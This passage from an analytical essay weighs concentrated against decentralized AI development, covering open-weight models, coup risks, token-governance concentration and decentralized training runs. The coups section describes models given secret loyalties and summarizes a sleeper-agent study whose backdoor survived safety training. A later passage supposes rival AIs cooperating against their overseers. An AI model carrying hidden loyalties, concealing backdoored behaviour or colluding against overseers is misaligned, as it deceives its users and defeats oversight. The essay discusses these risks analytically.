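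Although Buterin is the best-known critic of Plan C, his own plan calls for a few closely supervised AIs, and divides the supervision rather than the AI. This may be the most promising common ground in the dispute, since safety researchers mainly want someone to be able to stop a dangerous system, and Buterin mainly doesn't want one company or government to hold that power alone.

### Open models behind the frontier

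Most real competition comes from models somewhat behind the best ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin thinks the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, although he notes that users can often remove a model's safeguards easily.

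Buterin sympathizes with the Chinese labs. American critics call them "distillation attackers" for training their models partly on the outputs of closed American models, an insult Buterin finds hard to take seriously. He thinks the Chinese models protect countries that would otherwise depend on a few foreign companies.

A delay of several months gives defenders time if they use it. In early December 2026, US security agencies issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight large companies joined the government in urging a rapid switch to quantum-resistant encryption. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) took this as a warning that AI will gain abilities nobody had listed in advance. He thought some could be frightening, and more so if American companies' closed models were not well ahead of the rest.

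This is a strong argument for letting a few labs find such things first, but their lead has to be long enough for others to fix their systems. A company can install a software patch in days, whereas replacing the encryption in banks, cars and medical devices takes years. A seven-month lead would protect the organizations that move fastest and leave most of the others exposed.

Some people who want to stop frontier development don't want to ban open weights. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the urgent danger is AI that improves itself, which takes enormous computing power, and that only the frontier labs have both the computing power and good enough models. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, so he has a stake in this conclusion. He also believes the frontier labs' internal models are pulling away from open ones, while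 Hedlin says the gap between open models and the best American closed models is narrowing. Both could be right, because the labs' internal models are ahead of those they sell.

The argument distinguishes limiting frontier development from limiting who can use existing models, which slogans on both sides conflate. A government could limit how fast anyone advances the frontier and still let thousands of companies adapt and run less advanced models. Buterin had a similar idea in 2023, which was to ban extremely advanced research and require all permitted models to be open. But the arrangement is only as safe as the limit on the frontier, because whatever the leading labs build will probably be available to everyone within a year or so.

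### AI-enabled coups

Fear of a monopolist is sometimes treated as a libertarian concern that safety researchers ignore. Several of them have studied it in detail. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in a stable democracy. They describe three dangers:

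- **AI that is loyal to one person.** As Buterin also fears, a leader whose AI replaces soldiers, police and officials no longer needs anyone's cooperation.
- **Secret loyalties.** A lab's chief executive, or a few engineers, could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its users. Armies and ministries might then install it without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A group that alone controls the best AI could use it to plan, hack and design weapons far better than its opponents.

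Hubinger's earlier research makes secret loyalties more plausible. In January 2024 he and colleagues trained models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour and in some tests taught the model to hide it better. The result shows that an insider's backdoor could survive the usual checks, though not that any lab has secretly planted one, since the researchers planted this behaviour themselves.

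Step 4 of Plan C would require some group to have exclusive access to the world's most powerful AI, at least for a while. Alexander therefore needs to explain how everyone else would know that the group had not given the AI a hidden loyalty or decided to keep its power. The group's good intentions today are a weak guarantee, because its leaders could be replaced or change their minds.

Davidson and his colleagues want AIs that refuse to help with a coup no matter who gives the order, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and several organizations with access to the most powerful capabilities. They don't conclude that labs should publish everything. Open weights would make access less exclusive and let outsiders search a model for backdoors. But they wouldn't stop a president from replacing the army with obedient machines, and they would give the same capabilities to people who want to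 use them for murder.

The risk of a seizure of power changes the arithmetic considerably. Suppose that a single developer has a 30% chance of using its AI to take over, or of letting a government do so, and that this falls in proportion as the number of developers rises. The numbers are again invented, and the total is the chance of at least one of the two disasters:

| Developers | Catastrophic release | Seizure of power | Either |
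|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 31% |
| 2 | 4% | 15% | 18% |
| 4 | 8% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 10 | 18% | 3% | 21% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.6% | 64% |

The safest number here is about four. When the risks are small, the total is roughly np + s/n, where p is each developer's chance of a catastrophic release and s is a monopolist's chance of seizing power. This is lowest when:

n = √(s/p)

Suppose the risk from concentrated power is 30% with one AI developer and is divided by the number of developers as more join, while each developer adds a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is then lowest with about four developers (3.9). If defences contain nine in ten dangerous releases, the safest number rises to about 12. If each developer instead has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, it falls below two.

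The formula treats extinction and dictatorship as equally bad, so somebody who thinks extinction is much worse should want fewer developers. It also assumes that four developers wouldn't form a cartel, and somebody who expects cartels should want more developers. Still, it explains how reasonable people who share both fears can recommend anything from one international project to a dozen competing labs. Thousands of uncontrolled AGI developers are much harder to justify on these assumptions, unless each is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe or defences are nearly perfect.

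### What would change people's minds

Verdon and Buterin should become less confident in competition if one lab's lead began growing every month even though its rivals had plenty of money and chips. That would mean AI had begun to improve in the way Buterin described to 80,000 Hours, and that more competitors would not restrain the leader for long. It would also count heavily against the hope that defence keeps up if someone killed many people with an altered open-weight model where the defenders had equally good AI, or if several rival AIs cooperated against the people meant to use them to check one another.

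Verdon trusts customers to select safe AIs, so their behaviour is a fair test of his argument. If companies kept buying a model that served them well but harmed other people, and courts were too slow to make them pay, he would need another mechanism for keeping AIs safe.

Alexander's position depends on the most careful lab having a large enough lead and on labs trusting each other. If that lab reached a dangerous level of capability with a lead of only two or three weeks, or if the careful labs tried to pause together and failed, Plan C would lose the steps that distinguish it from an ordinary race. An auditor who found a hidden loyalty in a leading lab's model would weaken his position even more. But a leading lab would answer much of Buterin's criticism of the plan if it made a real sacrifice by stopping for several months, let outsiders verify that it had stopped, and came back with a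 convincing safety method.

Supporters of SURA can watch what happens when a lab pauses or people resign. Alexander's warning would look right if competitors used a frontier lab's pause to overtake it with weaker safeguards. It would look much too pessimistic if they slowed down as well, or if a wave of resignations led Congress to pass a binding limit. Irving's temporary pause would provide some of this evidence for a modest sacrifice, and any leading lab could try it without permission.

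The most useful thing to measure may be how long it takes most hospitals, banks and power companies to fix a serious flaw after a closed model discovers it. Governments could record this time and compare it with the four to seven months before open models can find the same flaw. If repairs regularly took less time than that, Buterin could argue that wide access to AI was becoming safe for that kind of danger. If they took two years, even people who distrust the supervisors would find it hard to reject the case for keeping the strongest models under supervision.

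## How decentralized the projects are in practice

The debate over whether there should be many AIs or a few assumes that people can spread control over AI if they want to. Crypto-AI projects have been trying to do this for several years, and outsiders can check some of the results because blockchains are public. Ownership, computing power and decision-making need to be checked separately, because a network can have thousands of token holders but only a few large ones, or run on computers supplied by strangers while one company makes the decisions.

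### Who holds the votes

A common measure of concentration is the Nakamoto coefficient, which takes its name from Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. It is the smallest number of holders who together control more than half of the votes. If p₁ is the largest holder's share, p₂ the next largest and so on, then:

N = the smallest k for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ > 50%

A dictatorship scores 1, and a club of 1,000 members with equal votes scores 501.

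*Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) applied this measure to 52 decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which make decisions by token vote and let holders lend their votes to delegates. The median coefficient was 2, so in at least half of the DAOs, one or two delegates held a majority of the delegated votes. The largest delegate held a median of 41.6% of the delegated votes, and the five largest together held a median of 88.7%.

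These DAOs were of many kinds, so the result doesn't prove that any particular AI project is as concentrated. But most crypto-AI projects use the same voting method, so they need some reason to expect less concentration.

*Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out that the coefficient ignores everyone outside the smallest group that holds a majority. If two holders have 30% and 25%, the score is 2 whether the remaining 45% belongs to one person or to 10,000. Counting blockchain addresses can also mislead. One person can own many addresses, which makes a network look more dispersed than it is, and large balances that nobody can vote with can make it look more concentrated. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that the two largest balances of UNI, the voting token of the crypto exchange Uniswap, were in the governance system's own account and an address for destroyed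 tokens, which a careless count would treat as the most powerful voters.

The value of AI tokens is also concentrated in a few projects. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined 979 tokens connected with AI agents and found that ten projects accounted for 57.8% of their total value, while 39.2% of the tokens were worth less than $100,000 each. This concentration is evidence against the hope that tokens will fund thousands of small developers, but it doesn't show who controls any one project.

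*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes research by Mafrur, who reaches a harsher verdict and calls most AI token projects an "illusion of decentralized AI" because people mainly use the tokens to speculate and most of the computation happens off the blockchain. The point about speculation is serious, but the one about computation is weaker, because nobody could afford to train a large model on a blockchain, and decentralization depends on who owns the machines that do the work.

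### Stake and rewards on Bittensor

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) is the most detailed study of a single AI network. It draws on 6.7 million daily records of stake, earnings and performance for 121,567 wallets, collected from all 64 of Bittensor's subnets and covering March 2023 to February 2025.

In the median Bittensor subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1% of the wallets (four or fewer in a subnet of 500) together held a majority of the stake. Bittensor relies on an honest majority of stake to stop validators from overpaying their friends, so it is a weakness that so few wallets can control a majority.

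The 90% figure makes the network look somewhat more concentrated than it is. Most of the wallets belonged to miners, who earn tokens by doing AI work and have no role in grading it. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. A validator's stake can also include tokens that other people have placed behind it, so ownership may be less concentrated than control. But holders who never check how a validator uses their votes do little to restrain it.

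Lui and Sun also argue that Bittensor rewards wealth more than good work. Miners' rewards had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake but only 0.1 to 0.3 with their performance, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

This criticism is weaker for miners than for validators. Under the payment formula in the same paper, a miner's pay depends on the validators' ratings and the validators' stake, not on the miner's own stake. Successful miners may leave their earnings staked, which would produce the same correlation between stake and pay. The performance score also measures how far validators agree about a miner, so it isn't an independent test of quality. Validators, however, do earn more under the formula when they have more stake.

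As a remedy, Lui and Sun suggest ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, the level that only the richest 12% of wallets exceed. In their calculations, it would then take about 20% of wallets to form a majority, instead of 1–2%. But a rich holder could split the same stake among many wallets, which would be hard to detect in a network that lets people join anonymously.

Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, so they have a commercial reason to find fault with Bittensor, but their data are public and anyone can repeat the calculations. A bigger limitation is that the records stop the day before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets. Without newer figures, the 90% can't be assumed to describe the network today.

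### The largest decentralized training runs

Computing power has the most impressive success story. In March 2026 the startup Covenant AI published Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that it had trained over the internet through Bittensor. At the time it was the largest run of its kind. Earlier projects had approved their participants in advance, whereas anyone with suitable hardware could join this one. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how each round worked:

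1. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for about 20 minutes on an assigned share of the text.
2. It compressed the resulting changes more than 146-fold, mainly by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers and saving the rest for later rounds.
3. A validator tested a sample of the contributions to see whether they improved the model. If a contribution helped more with random text than with the participant's assigned text, the validator marked it down, since the participant had probably copied someone else's work.
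4. Everyone downloaded the best contributions, averaged them and began the next round from the same updated model.

Exchanging the changes took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent roughly 94.5% of their time training. The same step took more than eight minutes for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model. Slow internet connections are therefore a much less serious obstacle than most people expected a few years ago.

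The finished model, Covenant-72B, roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% to LLaMA's 65.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 80.6% to LLaMA's 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models were trained on different text. In the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark describes Covenant-72B as the sort of model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the test scores support his assessment.

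On average, only about 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost far more than a home computer. Cloudflare, a large American internet company, stored the changes that participants exchanged. Strangers could supply computing power, but Covenant AI designed the model, chose the training text and adjusted the settings when progress slowed.

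Training runs can be compared by the number of operations they take, which is roughly six per parameter for every word or word fragment in the training text. Covenant-72B therefore took about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^23, operations. The table uses the same rule for three other decentralized models and includes the research group Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of.

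| Model | Parameters | Words and fragments | Who supplied the computers | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributed machines | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved partners, about 14 at the peak | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware, about 17 at a time | 4.8 × 10^23 |
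| Grok 4 | Not public | Not public | xAI | 5 × 10^26 |

So far, wider participation has come with smaller training runs. Pluralis splits its model among the participants, so none of them needs a machine big enough for the whole model. This let it use 330 machines, but the run used only about one-eighteenth as much computation as Covenant-72B.

Size can also be a misleading measure of success. When Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience, a model from Nous Research's Psyche network, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, a test with four answer choices per question, on which guessing would score about 25%. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that Macrocosmos, another developer on Bittensor, later began training a 100-billion-parameter model, Orion-100B, but stopped after two days because of the cost. By then the model had processed 1.1 billion words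 and fragments, a thousandth as many as Covenant-72B. At the reported speed of 9,000 per second, matching Covenant-72B's total would have taken almost four years.

### How long catching up would take

Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown about fivefold. If both trends continue, the time needed to catch up is:

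T = ln(G) / ln(d / f)

If frontier training runs are now 1,000 times as large as decentralized ones, and decentralized runs grow 20-fold each year while frontier runs grow fivefold, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year. It would then close in ln(1,000) / ln(4), or about five years. Epoch AI's estimate is five and a half years, which would fit a gap of around 2,000.

Whether and when decentralized runs would catch up depends heavily on the growth rates. They would catch up in ten years if they grew tenfold a year, but never if they grew only fivefold a year.

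The faster growth may already have ended. INTELLECT-1 finished in late 2024, and Covenant-72B, which used eight times as much computation, appeared about 16 months later. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, the same rate as for frontier training runs. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to rely on the 20-fold figure, which includes years when decentralized runs were very small and easy to scale up.

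Finding enough computers is likely to be harder than connecting them. Epoch AI calculates that a network with the peak capacity of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. This is 40 times what Covenant-72B needed but 4% of what Grok 4 used. A network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could perform around 3 × 10^27. Bitcoin shows that tokens can pay for hardware on that scale, but its miners don't have to find customers for an AI model. Frontier labs would also keep growing while such a network was being built.

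Adding participants can make training less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which dividing the work among eight groups of computers had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued to 10,000 groups, the network would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training at frontier scale is probably technically feasible but unlikely this decade, because the networks won't assemble enough computing power.

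The gap may be smaller than the comparison with Grok 4 suggests. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discussed a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 operations. A commenter noted that the strongest ones may have used more. For a model at that limit, the gap is about 200-fold, and the same optimistic growth rates would close it in just under four years. But the figure also implies that Anthropic gets much more out of each operation than older labs did. A decentralized network could use as much computation as Anthropic and still produce a worse model unless it also learned Anthropic's methods.

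### Ocean's exit from the ASI Alliance

The distribution of a project's tokens and computers doesn't determine who makes decisions when people disagree. The ASI Alliance had told its members that they could leave, and Ocean Protocol did so on 9 October 2025. Its foundation withdrew its directors and resigned immediately, saying it wanted independent finances for its token, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. A division of an ordinary company can't leave by its own decision, so in this respect the alliance was as decentralized as it had promised.

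The shared token was harder to divide. Ergin reports in *Ocean Protocol Foundation Reshapes Strategy by Exiting AI Alliance* that by the time Ocean left, holders had exchanged 81% of Ocean's tokens for the alliance's token, FET. People who had bought into Ocean now held the token of an alliance that no longer included it.

A dispute about money followed. Unchained reports that data from Bubblemaps, which traces blockchain transactions, suggest Ocean had converted 661 million of its own tokens into about 286 million FET, worth $191 million. By 14 October, nearly 270 million FET, then worth $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a broker for private sales. People often move tokens to an exchange before selling them, but the transfers don't prove that a sale took place or was improper.

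Humayun Sheikh, the alliance's chairman, accused Ocean of making unauthorized transfers and offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the people authorized to sign for OceanDAO's wallet. On 24 October, the news site Cointelegraph said in a post reproduced by Bubblemaps that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET to settle the legal dispute, but the post is not evidence that Ocean did so.

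The public blockchain let outsiders follow the money within days, which they couldn't have done with a company's bank account. But the records didn't show who had approved the transfers or whether those people had the right to. Although the alliance wanted to govern superintelligence openly, its chairman had to offer a reward to learn who controlled a partner's wallet.

### Who can change the rules

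Bittensor had a similar crisis six months later. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI, whose record-breaking model was the network's best advertisement, announced it was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of punishing it and of keeping control over the whole network. The price of TAO, Bittensor's main token, fell 15% before partly recovering.

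Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Steeves had cut off new tokens to the company's subnets, removed its moderation rights and pressured it by selling tokens. Steeves denied that he could suspend a subnet's rewards, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. TAO Daily, a site for the network's supporters, asked in *The Bittensor Schism* whether Dare was a whistleblower or had carried out a $10 million "rug pull", in which a founder abandons a project and leaves its token holders with the losses.

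The two sides disagree about Steeves's conduct, but Bittensor's formal arrangements were already quite centralized. Crowdfund Insider's *Covenant AI Announces Exit from Bittensor Project After Calling it Decentralization “Theatre”* (2026) reports that a "triumvirate" of three people managed the shared wallet that approves updates to the network. If two signatures were enough, the Nakamoto coefficient for changing Bittensor's software would be 2, however many people owned TAO. Dare claims that one person actually had control, which would make the coefficient 1.

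A large token holder may have power over a project without formal authority. On Bittensor, a subnet's funding depends on the market for its token, so someone who sells enough of the token can hurt the subnet without breaking any rule. The blockchain records the sale but not whether the seller wanted to punish someone or just needed the money.

The quarrel hurt the network's reputation more than it hurt the open parts of the system. Covenant AI had published its model under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it, so neither Dare nor Steeves could withdraw it. Replacing the team was harder. TAO Daily quotes Steeves promising "We are going to train 1 Trillion", meaning a model with a trillion parameters. His replacement project, Teutonic, gives all of a subnet's rewards to whoever has submitted the best model so far, until someone submits a better one. By August it had published Dendrite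 Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a model about a seventh the size of Covenant-72B. Anyone can enter the contest, but strangers no longer have to pool their computers, and the format probably favours whoever can afford the most chips.

Founders or companies also have the most direct control at the ASI Alliance, Sentient and Venice. That is normal for young organizations and can work well, but it is hard to reconcile with advertising that nobody is in charge.

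### The strongest open models come from China

Most people who want a powerful model they can run themselves download one from a Chinese company rather than use one from a token network. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls China's AI industry a "heavily open-weight ecosystem", and its best models are only months behind the closed American ones. Covenant-72B, which was trained through a token network, performed at the level of a model from 2023.

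The Chinese models are strong enough to raise safety questions that have hardly come up for token networks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received. Anyone can download GLM 5.3, so no supervisor could withdraw it.

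This success supports part of the case for decentralization, because it shows that users can escape dependence on a few American labs and that the US government can't turn off every capable model. But another part of the case, the claim that only a token can fund open AI, is wrong, at least for now. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and other Chinese developers belong to large technology companies.

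A supply of free models from a few Chinese companies is still concentrated, and the Chinese government can influence whether those companies release new versions. Users who have downloaded a model such as GLM 5.3 can keep using it, but they can't train its successor themselves. Token networks could still be valuable as a backup source of new models if the companies stopped releasing them.

Open projects without tokens compete with them for that purpose. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a training run that Open Athena began in August 2026 with a full-time team of ten. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses 23 billion of them for each word or word fragment, and the plan was to train it for three months on 18 trillion words and word fragments. That would take about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. Open Athena publishes the design, the data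 and the progress of the run as it happens, so outsiders can learn far more about how to make such a model than they can from a typical Chinese release. One organization directs the work, but its openness would make it easier for somebody else to continue if that organization failed.

China's position is also somewhat encouraging for the token networks, because Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier with far less hardware than their American rivals. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But China's share is still enormous compared with the roughly 17 groups of chips that trained Covenant-72B at any one time.

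### "We are early"

Supporters of the token networks reply that critics are judging them too soon. Nous Research makes this case for Consilience in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, which says the run verified that the company could train a large model over ordinary internet connections, and that it would now move "from provability to performance". Engineering often does work this way, and a new technology can work before it outperforms established ones.

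Some evidence suggests that concentration falls as networks age. Lui and Sun measured it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all holders' shares, which is 1 when a single holder owns everything and falls as ownership spreads. Older Bittensor subnets had lower scores, but the decline levelled off at about 0.08 after six months. A subnet with 12 or 13 equal holders would have the same score, which is still far from mass ownership.

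Much of the wider market is hard to excuse as early-stage. *Web3 x AI Agents* followed 275 tokens over 17 months, and by the end nearly three in ten had stopped trading. It describes the typical AI-agent token as dormant rather than early-stage. Most of the tokens sold with the same argument appear to be nearly defunct, though a few networks may be starting something important.

The projects' better reply is that they don't have to match the frontier. The Decentralization Research Center reaches this conclusion in its October 2026 survey, where it found working alternatives everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, who wrote the survey, drew on interviews, on nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards, and on case studies by the Ethereum Foundation, Civic AI and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. They also found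 that most of the alternatives lie outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems.

The interviewees build or study the alternatives, and the builders wrote the case studies, so the survey is better evidence that such systems exist than that many people use them. But its main point is sound, since a clinic that wants to keep its patients' records private, or a town that wants a chatbot in a minority language, may be happy with a model two years behind the best. Epoch AI similarly expects decentralized training to produce useful open models that trail the frontier.

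This reply is much weaker for the projects that promise to decentralize AGI. If AGI first appears in a frontier data centre, a network that is two years behind will have no influence on what it is like or who controls it during those two years. The ASI Alliance and Sentient therefore need either to catch up or to show that AGI won't require frontier-scale training. Ben Goertzel hopes to show the second with Hyperon, his hybrid system for ordinary computers. A convincing result from Hyperon would strengthen his case more than another rise in the number of token holders.
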